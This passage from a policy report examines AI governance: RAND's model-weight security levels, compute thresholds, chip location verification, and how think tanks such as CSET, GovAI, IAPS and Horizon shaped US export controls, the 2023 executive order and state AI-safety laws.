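For each level, the team listed measures a developer should take. Many of the measures for the lower levels are simple, such as keeping fewer copies of the weights and giving fewer employees access to them. Higher levels require physical changes. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of the trillion-parameter model in the earlier example would take up about two terabytes. If a developer physically capped outgoing traffic at one megabyte a second, a thief using the whole connection would need 23 days to copy them out. The cap would still let customers receive more than 100,000 words a second.

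The RAND team thought that no developer could yet reach level 5, and that reaching it would probably take help from national security agencies. This shows governments where companies cannot manage alone. It also gives companies a respectable reason not to promise that level of protection.

The RAND scale gave companies and officials a common vocabulary. In February 2025 Google DeepMind adopted its levels in its safety framework, recommending level 2 for some dangerous capabilities and level 4 for a model that could fully automate AI research. That May, Anthropic introduced protections against roughly the attackers in level 3, but excluded sophisticated insiders, whom RAND's level 3 is meant to cover. A draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI called for developers to meet at least level 3, but under the final version they instead have to name the attackers they intend to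 stop. *AI 2027* also uses the scale, placing its fictional company at level 2 shortly before China steals from it.

A company can aim for a level and fall short of it, and RAND does not certify companies. The budgets in the table date from 2024, and AI agents can now do some of an attacker's work, so a defence designed against ten experts may face one person with good software. The levels also cover only model weights. A training method may fit in a short document or in one employee's memory, so a cap on outgoing traffic will not stop someone from taking it.

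### The case for regulating computing power

Security rules and limits on training both need a way to identify which models they should cover. Researchers at GovAI helped to develop the most influential approach, regulating AI through computing power. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which they wrote with colleagues from OpenAI and several universities, bases the case for this approach on four properties of AI chips.

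- **Detectable.** Outsiders can spot large data centres, as Epoch does.
- **Excludable.** A government can stop someone from getting a chip, whereas data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy.
- **Quantifiable.** Developers can count operations and report the total, and inspectors can check it.
- **Concentrated.** NVIDIA designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced machines for printing them.

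A government can use these properties to see who is building advanced AI and to influence who gets the means to do it. The simplest such rule is a threshold. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the 2023 US executive order set a reporting threshold of 10^26. The trillion-parameter model in the earlier example used 1.02 × 10^26, just over the US threshold. Training it on 16 trillion tokens instead of 17 trillion would have used 0.96 × 10^26, below the threshold, and produced an almost equally capable model.

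Any fixed threshold has this problem, but two trends make it worse over time. One is the steady improvement in algorithms, which also complicates Hendrycks's pause. Epoch's researchers estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of language-model performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match the performance of a 10^26 model two years later with an eighth of the compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

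The other trend is the use of more compute at inference, when a finished model is run. A model can produce better answers if it reasons for longer or makes many attempts and picks the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives an example in which a capability that would otherwise need 10^26 training operations needs only 10^24, because the developer compensates with more compute at inference. The existing threshold rules it examines all count training compute, and none attaches any duty to inference. Developers can also stay below a threshold by modifying a smaller existing model or reusing parts of one.

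Inference cannot always replace training. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) notes that a model as old as GPT-4 might make poor use of 100,000 times its normal inference compute. Inference also runs on chips and takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so a developer who uses it to reduce training compute needs more compute every time the model runs. Shifting compute from training to inference therefore weakens the case for training thresholds more than the case for monitoring chips and data centres.

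*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* suggests a second threshold, perhaps 10^24 operations, for models whose later training lets them benefit from long reasoning. This would close part of the gap, but it would cover many more developers, including companies and universities with a few hundred chips, because about 320 H100s could do 10^24 operations in three months.

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), GovAI's researchers offer a better defence of the threshold, as an initial filter. Regulators can apply it before anyone has tested a model, since developers know roughly how much compute a training run will use before it starts. They can then use capability tests to decide which models need strict rules. The filter can be crude as long as officials revise it often and can add dangerous models that fall below it, though neither is easy if legislators write the number into a statute.

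Any rule based on chips also depends on knowing where they are. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank, published evidence in 2025 that smugglers were taking substantial quantities of AI chips into China. It has studied location verification as one remedy. A trusted server sends a request to a chip, which replies with a digital signature that no other chip can produce, and the server times the exchange. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within about 1,000 kilometres of the server, because the signal has to travel both ways.

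IAPS reports that the Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, drew on this work. The check costs little and does not reveal what a customer is computing. But a slow reply could mean either that the network was slow or that the chip was far away, and a smuggler can disconnect the chip from the internet. Officials would then know that the chip had stopped responding, but would still have to find it.

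## How research reaches officials and legislators

A proposal such as location checks for chips has no effect until a legislator or official takes it up, and few of them have time for long reports. Irwin (2026), in *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign Congress is...*, found that no member of the House of Representatives appeared to employ anyone who worked only on AI. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, was about to hire the first. In other offices, an aide handles AI along with several other subjects. Technical knowledge usually comes from committee staff, whose briefings the aide adapts to the member's priorities. The centres therefore try to reach aides as much as politicians.

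| Channel | What the centre supplies | Who receives it | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testimony | A written statement and a five-minute speech | Committee members and staff | Nearly everything |
| Consultation | Written comments | The agency that asked | Usually the comments |
| Commission | Briefings and data | Commissioners and their staff | The final report |
| Private briefing | A talk or a short memo | Aides, agency officials, military leaders | Only what participants disclose |
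| Closed workshop | Experts and an agenda | Invited participants | Sometimes a report |
| Draft legislative text | Wording, or comments on it | The staff writing the bill | The bill, but not who shaped it |
| Press exclusive | An early copy of a study | A newspaper and its readers | The article and the study |
| Fellowship | A trained person, often with salary paid | A congressional office, agency or think tank | Often the fellow's name and host |

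### Testimony, consultations and commissions

Helen Toner, then CSET's director of strategy, testified on AI and trade secrets before a House Judiciary subcommittee on 7 May 2025. The official transcript, the House Judiciary Committee's *Protecting Our Edge* (2025), lists eight of the subcommittee's 16 members as present. The subcommittee's chair, Darrell Issa, opened by warning that disclosure rules would hand American secrets to foreign rivals. Toner argued that secrecy and transparency rarely conflict, because companies most need to protect their models, algorithms and data, while the government most needs to know about test results, risk management and how companies use AI internally. Where the two overlap, she said, companies could report through secure channels or give access to auditors bound by confidentiality.

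Toner made five recommendations to Congress:

- expand security cooperation between government and AI companies
- increase transparency, including through protection for whistleblowers
- invest in secure hardware and data centres
- make it legally easier for companies to cooperate on safety and to vet their staff
- question companies about their cybersecurity

Toner was one of five witnesses. Another, Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told the members that export controls had been futile so far, while Toner said they had been a huge success, or at least showed signs of it. Legislators have no way to settle such a dispute during a hearing. The trade newsletter Export Compliance Daily reported her remarks on chips in *Lawmakers Hear Mixed Feedback on How Best to Protect AI Tech Lead* (2025), although export controls were not among her five recommendations.

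CSET's other appearance before Congress in 2025 was on 23 July, when William Hannas, a former CIA officer, spoke to the Senate Small Business Committee about Chinese industrial espionage. He complained that it was "impossible to condense volumes of research into five minutes", according to the committee's *Innovation in the Crosshairs* (2026).

Hannas was more effective when he answered questions. He recalled reviewing bids for a large government contract and noticing by chance that one leading bidder was promoting an American professor who belonged to a Chinese talent programme. He said the government should instead have lists to check bidders against. Ernst, who had introduced the INNOVATE Act months earlier, replied that the story showed why her bill was needed. Four senators later sent Hannas written questions, which he could answer at greater length.

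A centre can reuse testimony. In April 2026 Toner spoke to the Senate Judiciary Committee about distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of another developer's model. She adapted her written statement from one she had submitted a year earlier (Toner, 2026). At the new hearing she also spoke about loss of control, telling Senator Josh Hawley that, as things stood, the winner of a race between the United States and China would be the AI (CSET, 2026).

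In less formal sessions, members of Congress can raise more topics, which can leave little time for any one proposal. At a House Oversight subcommittee's roundtable, members asked about chatbots handling government data, fake pornography, energy use and whether humanity was engineering its own destruction, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Dave Min's office. Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, said he didn't think AI would kill us but that the government should still seriously fund safety research.

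Anyone, including a research centre, may answer a government consultation before its deadline. CSET's workforce team answered the Trump administration's request for information on high-skilled immigration, and GovAI was commenting on federal AI plans as early as 2022. Getting noticed is difficult. When the White House consulted in early 2025 on its AI Action Plan, a list of federal policies to promote and secure American AI, it received more than 10,000 comments. IAPS's *2025 Year in Review* (2025) says that the plan's provisions on location verification and research priorities reflect its recommendations, and a CSET analyst recognised some of his centre's earlier advice in the plan. With so many comments, however, these matches do not show whose advice officials used.

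A commission has more time to absorb research. Congress created the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology to study the subject and recommend action, and the commission published its main report in April 2025. CSET's biotechnology team briefed the commission and says the findings directly informed its final recommendations, but does not say which ones. Commissions draw on many contributors. They also only give advice, so a centre whose idea reaches the final report still has to persuade Congress.

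### Briefings, draft bills and the press

In a private briefing, officials can ask questions they would avoid in public. In 2025 CSET's analysts briefed congressional aides, US security agencies and allied governments, and advised military leaders. Outsiders cannot check whether a briefing included the cautions in the published study. A briefing's effect can also disappear when the aide who heard it changes jobs.

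Some aides write bills and amendments themselves, and members commonly rely on them for expertise, according to *On exporting agency to Washington, DC* (ethanelasky, 2026). The post advises AI safety researchers to bring aides a memo of half a page to three pages. It also warns that aides prioritize people from their own district, which puts most think tanks at a disadvantage.

The post shows how early negotiations over a bill can escape public view. It followed an AI policy event in Washington in November 2026, held under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. People involved in writing a bill told ethanelasky about possible conditions for independent verification organisations, the outside evaluators that the government would license. Some would require an evaluator to be a for-profit company, wait before hiring former employees of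 AI companies, or refuse money from funders linked to those companies. The for-profit condition alone would exclude METR, a charity. The discussions were oral, so there was no text to publish, and ethanelasky could not name the people involved. An organisation that isn't invited to such discussions may learn of a condition like this only when the bill appears.

Legislators sometimes share their ideas with a wider audience. In 2026, Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, floated a bill at The Curve, an AI conference. It combined parts of two existing bills, one on reporting AI incidents and one on shutting models down. Moran, who had introduced the first and co-sponsored the second, told Irwin that he was looking at their proposal.

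Tax law also affects how centres take part in drafting bills. Urging aides to adopt particular wording generally counts towards a charity's lobbying limit, but technical advice that a committee requests in writing does not. A centre that committees already consult can therefore help with more drafting than a newcomer of the same size.

Closed workshops are easier to reconcile with openness when they lead to a public report. CSET's 2025 workshop on automated AI research did, so readers could follow the arguments even though most speakers were anonymous. But organisers still decide whom to invite, and a narrow guest list could make a minority view look like consensus.

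In a press exclusive, a centre gives one newspaper early access to a study in the hope of prominent coverage, and can time the article to coincide with a hearing or another event. The newspaper may, however, favour the most striking finding over the most important one. In 2025, CSET gave *The Wall Street Journal* an exclusive on its study of Chinese military contracts. The study was then the main subject of an October conference where John Moolenaar, chairman of the House committee on China, gave the keynote speech. CSET says the study also informed congressional oversight of chip exports.

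Centres can also time their work to the government's schedule. IAPS published a rapid analysis when the AI Action Plan came out and held an expert panel the next day. Officials and reporters were looking for explanations then, and a more thorough study a few months later might have had fewer readers.

### The Horizon fellowship

Briefings and reports don't provide an office with staff who work on AI every day. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit in Washington, places specialists in AI and biotechnology in government offices and think tanks. Its co-founder and its senior director for programmes both used to work at CSET.

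Applicants for the 2027 fellowship answer written questions, attend interviews, provide references and do a short paid work test, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), which reproduces Horizon's call. They don't need policy experience. From January to March, those selected train part-time and online in how the federal government works and how to write memos. In April and May they apply to host offices with Horizon's help, and most receive several offers. They usually start work in the summer and can stay for up to two years.

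Each fellow is a full-time specialist whose salary Horizon pays and whose work the host directs. Base pay is $78,000 a year for junior fellows, who can be placed only at think tanks, $130,000 for fellows and at least $190,000 for senior fellows. With allowances for benefits and training, a mid-level fellow costs Horizon about $150,000 a year.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service had placed more than 80 fellows between 2022 and January 2026 and was preparing its largest group yet, of 35, according to its job advertisement *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)* (2026). Over 90% of former fellows have moved into full-time jobs in policy or government. These numbers are small for Washington, but one specialist can matter a great deal to an office that has no other. TechCongress, a similar programme, placed 15 technologists in congressional offices and committees through its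 2026 fellowship, according to its *Where They're Serving*.

*The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023), an article in *Fortune*, summarised Politico's October 2023 investigation of these placements. Politico found that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer was then leading an inquiry into AI regulation, and each of his three main partners in it had a fellow working on AI or a related issue. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had recently proposed licences for AI developers. His fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Critics feared that the fellows would draw attention to long-term risks and away from rules that would restrict companies sooner. Many of the people Politico spoke to also saw a conflict of interest.

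In the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* (November 2025), Horizon said that it takes no policy positions, does not screen applicants for ideology, and leaves fellows' work entirely to their hosts. The newspaper counted nine Horizon fellows placed with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats. A source close to Horizon said that some fellows were sceptical of export controls and of effective altruism.

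The reply argues convincingly that Horizon does not give its fellows orders, and neither article gives evidence that it does. But offices take fellows because nobody else there knows the subject, so even without orders, a fellow's own view of which risks matter will affect the advice that a senator receives.

### Jason Matheny's career

Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, has worked in both policy research and government. He held several senior posts in the Biden White House from March 2021 to June 2022, between leaving CSET and taking over RAND.

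At the White House, Matheny recruited Ben Buchanan, who ran CSET's CyberAI project, to help shape the administration's AI policy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Matheny used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets federal agencies borrow specialists from universities and nonprofits. Georgetown University kept paying Buchanan and the government reimbursed it every month, so taxpayers covered his salary, unlike in a Horizon placement. Buchanan later helped design the restrictions on advanced chip exports to China. He told the newspaper that he had followed all the ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior White House staff.

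Matheny continued to supply the administration with research while at RAND. In October 2023 he told an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had informed new export controls and a major executive action due the following week. He also once sat on Horizon's advisory board.

Someone who moves between these jobs knows which questions officials need answered and whom to call about them. This can make research much more useful, but it also favours a small circle of people who already know one another. The public usually learns little about these moves at the time. The documents on Buchanan's hiring came out through a freedom of information request, and the newspaper published its account about four years after Matheny left the White House.

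### Washington after January 2025

Presidential advisers usually leave with their president, so the centres lost much of their personal access to the White House when Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which ended work that some agencies had been consulting outside experts about. The Department of Homeland Security also dismissed the members of all its advisory committees that month.

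Most formal channels stayed open. Congress kept inviting the centres' researchers, the new administration held its own consultations, and, according to Buchanan, Trump has also used the personnel act to hire AI experts. The topics that interested officials changed more. IAPS described a shift towards innovation, infrastructure and the spread of AI, and both of CSET's appearances before Congress in 2025 were at hearings about protecting American technology from China.

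Conservative organisations also became more important as intermediaries. In 2026, the Horizon Institute for Public Service ran a workshop with the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that has a Conservative AI Policy Fellowship. Many earlier participants had gone on to programmes at one of the two organisations, according to Horizon's *AI Innovation Security Policy Workshop* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reported that more than 60 Trump loyalists, including Steve Bannon, signed a letter from the campaign group Humans First asking the president to examine and approve the most powerful models before release.

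By mid-2026 parts of the executive branch were looking for specialists again because of urgent security questions about the newest models. In July Horizon advertised an AI Rapid Response Fellowship for experienced people who could start in federal offices as soon as possible. It offered fellows $170,000 to $200,000 or more and senior fellows at least $250,000 (Ogar, 2026, *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)*). Applicants had to be US citizens, and Horizon preferred those with security clearances, who could start sooner.

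*The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) reports that a wave of new AI think tanks appeared in the city in 2023, most of them linked to effective altruism. GovAI was an established centre, but it had no permanent staff in Washington until it opened an office there. It now plans to expand its US policy research from that office. Its researchers have recently studied American jobs, data-centre construction, the military's use of AI and cyberattacks on the power grid, which matter to officials who have little interest in AI safety as such.

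GovAI also trains people itself. Its three-month Washington fellowship took 13 people in autumn 2025 and 17 in summer 2026. A separate part-time course is for people who already work in Congress, the executive branch or think tanks. Three groups had completed it by November. Teaching existing staff avoids having to find them a host and pay them a salary, but they have to fit AI around their other work.

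Many committee staff may soon be replaced. The majority party hires most of them, and Dille (2026), in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*, reported after the November elections that Democrats would take over the majority in January. Centres that had spent two years getting to know Republican committee staff would then have to start again with many of their replacements.

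## Four cases that test whether the research changed policy

It is fairly easy to find out which officials a centre has briefed, and much harder to find out whether they decided anything differently as a result. A convincing claim that research changed a policy needs evidence on four points:

- **Timing.** The research came before the decision.
- **Content.** The policy matches what the researchers recommended, ideally in a detail that few others proposed.
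- **Route.** A known person, meeting or document took the idea to someone who could act on it.
- **Counterfactual.** Without the research, the decision would probably have been different.

Timing and content are the easiest to check, but they prove little by themselves. IFP's *The H20 Problem* recommended that the US government stop H20 exports. NVIDIA had designed the chip for China to comply with American rules. Shortly after the paper came out, NVIDIA disclosed that the government had told it such exports broke existing restrictions. The government had made that decision before NVIDIA disclosed it, and possibly before the paper came out, so the match doesn't show that the paper influenced the decision.

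Tracing how research reached policy is harder because policy ideas rarely have a single source. The political scientist John Kingdon, in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, found that tracing an idea to its origin leads to an endless series of earlier origins. He thought it more useful to ask why officials were ready for the idea at a particular moment.

Much of the evidence about routes to influence comes from the centres' own impact reports, which are partly written for donors. These reports list successes and usually leave out advice that officials ignored. Several centres can also claim credit for the same decision. Their wording is often hard to disprove. CSET uses "inform" to describe how its biotechnology work affected policy, but research can inform a policy by supplying a footnote or by changing the outcome. Donald Abelson warned in *Do Think Tanks Matter?*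 (2002) that common measures such as press mentions and testimony show a think tank's visibility rather than its influence.

Officials may understate the influence of research because they want credit for their own work, or because admitting that a privately funded centre shaped a rule invites accusations of capture. Some rules also have to stay secret until they are ready. And some officials forget where they first met an idea. The sociologist Carol Weiss argued in the 1970s that research mostly affects policy by gradually changing how officials see a problem. But officials can also overstate the influence of research by citing a study to support something they had already decided to do.

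### Chip export controls

CSET argued for controls on chip technology in a series of papers in 2020 and 2021. Flynn (2020), in *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, advised the government to start with the machines that make chips. Firms in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands supplied about 94% of this equipment, and China would find it very hard to copy. Flynn thought AI chips themselves were "not yet a promising target", because cutting off the chips while still selling the machines would encourage China to make its own chips. This had happened before, when US controls stopped Intel from supplying processors for a Chinese supercomputer. China used its own processors instead, and the machine was the world's fastest for two years.

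Khan (2020) explained in a short brief, *Why AI Chips Matter*, that a country without modern AI chips could not compete because they were 100 to 10,000 times more cost-effective for training AI than older general-purpose chips. Khan wrote that a concerted effort by the United States and its allies could keep China from producing such chips for at least a decade. In *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, Khan (2021) then set out a sequence of options. Governments would first deny China the equipment for advanced chip factories. If that kept China dependent on imports, they could block chip sales to its military and other dangerous users while allowing ordinary commercial sales.

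On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced controls on chips and the equipment used to make them. *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI*, from CSIS, a large Washington think tank, called them "a genuine landmark in U.S.-China relations". The controls followed some of CSET's advice closely and went against other parts. The nanometre (nm) sizes in the table are names of chip generations, and smaller numbers are more advanced.

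| Issue | CSET's advice, 2020–21 | What the US government did |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment for advanced factories | Deny licences, with 16 nm as one possible cut-off | Restricted it in 2022, for factories making advanced processors at 16 or 14 nm and below |
| AI chips | Allow civilian sales, block military and other dangerous users | Required licences for the most advanced chips, whoever the Chinese buyer was |
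| Allies | Act together with the other supplier countries | Acted alone in 2022; Japan and the Netherlands followed in 2023 |
| Chips made abroad with US technology | Use extraterritorial rules sparingly | Applied them to advanced chips for the whole of China |
| Remote use of chips in data centres | Vet and control large purchases | No comparable control until November 2026 |

The research and the policy differ most on chips. Khan had warned in 2021 that broad chip controls "could severely and irreparably harm the U.S. semiconductor industry". However, CSET's *Silicon Twist*, published a few months before the rule, gave officials a reason to impose broader controls. It examined 66,000 Chinese military purchase records from 2020 and found 24 contracts for 97 AI chips, nearly all of them American designs. Controls aimed only at military buyers are hard to enforce when the orders are this small.

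The route is unusually well documented. Drawing on interviews with officials, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that many of Biden's senior technology advisers had developed their thinking at places such as CSET. Jason Matheny and Tarun Chhabra went from CSET to the White House, where Chhabra became senior director for technology at the National Security Council (NSC). Khan also joined the NSC. Chhabra worked with Chris McGuire, who came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), to identify where China's chip supply was most vulnerable. The administration's top security officials approved the general approach in summer 2021, and a first plan was ready by the end of that year.

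In the *Technology Protection* chapter of its 2021 final report, NSCAI, which Congress had created, also called for strict equipment controls in step with Japan and the Netherlands, and for only targeted controls on chips. But Matheny sat on the commission while he ran CSET, according to CSET's website, so NSCAI's advice was not independent of CSET's and does not offer a separate explanation for the policy.

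Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024) went much further, saying the controls gave every sign of "being carefully directed" by CSET. The magazine was right about the personal connections. But CSET's own papers advised against a blanket chip rule like the one adopted, so CSET is unlikely to have directed the policy. According to the Carnegie study, officials had other reasons for the rule. They expected small early restrictions on computing power to have large effects later, and the Pentagon was worried about how quickly China's armed forces were catching up.

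Some tightening of export controls after 2021 was likely whoever was advising the government, because policy was already moving in that direction. In 2019 the Dutch government declined to renew a licence for ASML to ship its most advanced machines to China, and in 2020 the Trump administration restricted foreign-made chips for the Chinese company Huawei.

A rule covering the whole country was less certain. The Treasury thought China would catch up regardless and that it was better to keep it dependent on American technology, and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo leaned toward the same view. NVIDIA lobbied against the controls in what one NSC official called a "scorched-earth campaign". Research by CSET and NSCAI helped answer the Treasury's objection by indicating that China lacked the expertise to build the necessary equipment. The argument still delayed the plan for most of a year. House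 Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in August 2022, and China's military response, then "enabled us to pull the trigger", one official told the Carnegie researchers.

Without CSET, therefore, the 2022 controls would probably have come later and been narrower and technically worse. It is harder to say how much its papers contributed. Matheny and Chhabra might have argued for much the same policy if they had come from another institution, though CSET had given them time to work out the details.

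### From the 2022 rule to remote access

BIS tightened the rules in October 2023, after NVIDIA had designed chips that fell just below the original limits. In January 2025 the departing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule, and later loosened the controls on sales to China. CSET's *Nvidia’s Campaign to Sell AI Chips to China Finally Pays Off* (2026) points to a WIRED article on this reversal and the lobbying by NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The people who had made CSET's arguments inside the White House had left by then, although the arguments were still available to officials.

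The rule of 19 November 2026 addresses a problem raised in Khan's 2021 paper, which was that a Chinese company could rent controlled chips through the cloud without importing any. Khan proposed vetting large customers and requiring licences. Under the new rule, a seller needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that gives companies based in China, or in certain other countries, more than a set amount of computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the limit is about 750 H100s.

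The timing and much of the content fit Khan's proposal, but there is no known chain of influence from the 2021 paper to the 2026 rule. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the NSC wrote the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) that he had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. The Treasury had been the most vocal opponent of strict controls four years earlier, and nobody has shown that CSET changed the Treasury's position. The gap was also common knowledge by then, as the House of Representatives had passed a bill in September 2024 to close it. CSET proposed the idea early, but officials had many later chances to hear it from someone else.

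### Whether the controls slowed China

Khan's forecast of at least a decade has not held up well. By "state-of-the-art" he meant chips of 16 nm or smaller, and in 2023 Huawei released a phone with a Chinese-made 7 nm processor. But the forecast assumed that the allies would act together, and China could buy important Dutch and Japanese machines until 2023. Khan was more accurate in his 2021 paper, which put China's limit at 7 nm without ASML's most advanced machines.

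Most of the evidence that the controls worked comes from people who favour them. Hanna Dohmen, a CSET analyst, said in 2025 that China still lagged significantly in chipmaking because of the controls on equipment. Alan Estevez, who ran BIS when it issued the 2022 rule and now advises CSET, thinks computing power is one of China's main constraints, according to Covington's *China Stands to Close Gap in Tech Race with Relaxed US Controls* (2026). He accepted in The Wire China's *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work* that there is "a time limit on how good these controls are going to be".

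The controls also did not fully cut China off from restricted chips. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted NVIDIA chips have reached China, according to a second-hand summary, AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including servers and cooling, that is enough power for about a million H100s. The estimate is uncertain, but even a tenth as many chips would be a serious failure of enforcement. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* noted that Chinese companies could also legally use third-party computing services.

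The equipment controls probably delayed Chinese chipmaking substantially, while smuggling, cloud access and policy reversals probably weakened the effect of the chip controls on Chinese AI. The gap between American and Chinese AI models has narrowed, but this doesn't prove that the controls failed, because China might have caught up sooner with unlimited chips.

### The 2023 executive order

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 made companies tell the government when they were training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. They also had to report the results of their safety tests and how they protected the model's weights. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. Owners of computing clusters had to report any that could in theory do 10^20 operations a second, roughly the capacity of 100,000 H100s.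 At that speed, a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in about twelve days.

In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND, which Matheny was running by then, had played a key role in drafting the order. It cited a recording of an internal RAND meeting and an AI researcher who knew about the drafting, and it listed the reporting requirements among the provisions RAND had advanced. RAND replied that its job was to share research and expertise with policymakers and that its funders had no influence over its findings. This reply addresses whether RAND's involvement was proper, but it gives little evidence of how much RAND changed the text.

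There is therefore strong evidence that RAND had a route to influence the order, and the timing fits. It is harder to attribute the order's content to RAND alone. *Frontier AI Regulation*, published in July 2023 by researchers from GovAI, AI companies and other institutions, had used 10^26 operations as an example of a threshold for potentially dangerous models. Anyone working on the order could have taken the number from there. Ben Buchanan, Matheny's recruit from CSET, was also at the White House.

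Biden would almost certainly have issued some order on AI without RAND. Public concern had risen sharply after the release of ChatGPT, and in July the White House had obtained voluntary promises on testing from seven companies. The research probably mattered more in turning a general wish for oversight into a legal duty with a measurable trigger, because few officials could have chosen a sensible number of operations alone.

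When Biden signed the order, no publicly known model had passed 10^26 operations. BIS proposed detailed rules for quarterly reports in September 2024 but had not finished them when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, ending the duty. The threshold has outlasted the order because state legislators adopted it.

### State laws after SB 1047

California's SB 1047 was the clearest attempt by a safety organisation to write its own ideas into law. Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024. The CAIS Action Fund co-sponsored it with two advocacy groups, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. In California, an outside group that sponsors a bill openly helps develop and promote it. Cause IQ lists two employees for the CAIS Action Fund in 2023.

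California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to write a safety plan and be able to shut a model down completely. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings. He argued that a smaller, specialised model could be just as dangerous, so the law might give the public a false sense of security.

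The Center for AI Safety's review of the year (2024) lists unions, more than 120 employees of leading AI companies and "77% of California voters" among the bill's supporters. The voter figure can only come from a poll, and answers to a poll about a complicated bill depend heavily on how the pollster describes it. This support did not change the governor's decision.

Newsom asked a group of academics and policy experts to suggest a different approach. Their final report, in June 2025, recommended more transparency, whistleblower protections, incident reporting and independent evaluation. Wiener used much of this in SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto. The other two groups sponsored the bill again, but the CAIS Action Fund did not. New York's legislature passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes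 that brought it closer to SB 53.

| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | RAISE Act (from January 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of model | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
| Financial threshold | Over $100 million to train the model | Over $500 million in annual revenue for the main duties | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
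| Published safety plan | Yes, with redactions | Yes | Yes |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
| Full shutdown capability | Yes | No | No |
| Ban on releasing models with unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No, dropped in negotiations |
| Yearly independent audit | Yes | No | No |
| Maximum fine for a first violation | 10% of the cost of the training compute, if harm results | $1 million | $1 million |

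Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is similar to the other two laws but restores SB 1047's requirement for yearly independent audits, beginning in 2028.

The ideas that survived the veto are mostly about disclosure. Developers must publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and California also protects whistleblowers. The rules that could have stopped a release were dropped. A 10% penalty under SB 1047 on a model that cost $100 million to train would have been $10 million, ten times the maximum for a violation of SB 53. The surviving duties were easier for the largest companies to accept because several of them already published safety frameworks voluntarily.

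That makes it hard to say how much SB 1047 changed the later laws. California might have passed a transparency law anyway, given the companies' existing practice and similar requirements in Europe. But Newsom convened his experts in response to SB 1047, and their report gave Wiener a politically acceptable basis for a second attempt. The CAIS Action Fund therefore helped bring about a law it had not sponsored, which was much weaker than the one it wanted.

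### The 2025 AI Action Plan

In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, with more than 90 recommended federal actions. The plan called for officials to explore using location verification to keep advanced chips out of countries of concern, as IAPS had recommended. It also called for research on interpretability (understanding how models work internally), control and robustness, and gave the Center for AI Standards and Innovation a role in testing frontier models for national security risks. Owen Daniels, an analyst at CSET, saw some of his centre's advice in the plan. He told the BBC that the "major challenge here is going to be implementation".

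However, many others had asked for the same things. Anthropic's submission, for example, urged the government to keep and strengthen its ability to test models for national security risks. IAPS's idea of location verification may have reached the White House through Congress, since Senator Tom Cotton had introduced the Chip Security Act two months before the plan came out. But the Center for a New American Security, another think tank, had also studied ways to build such checks into chips.

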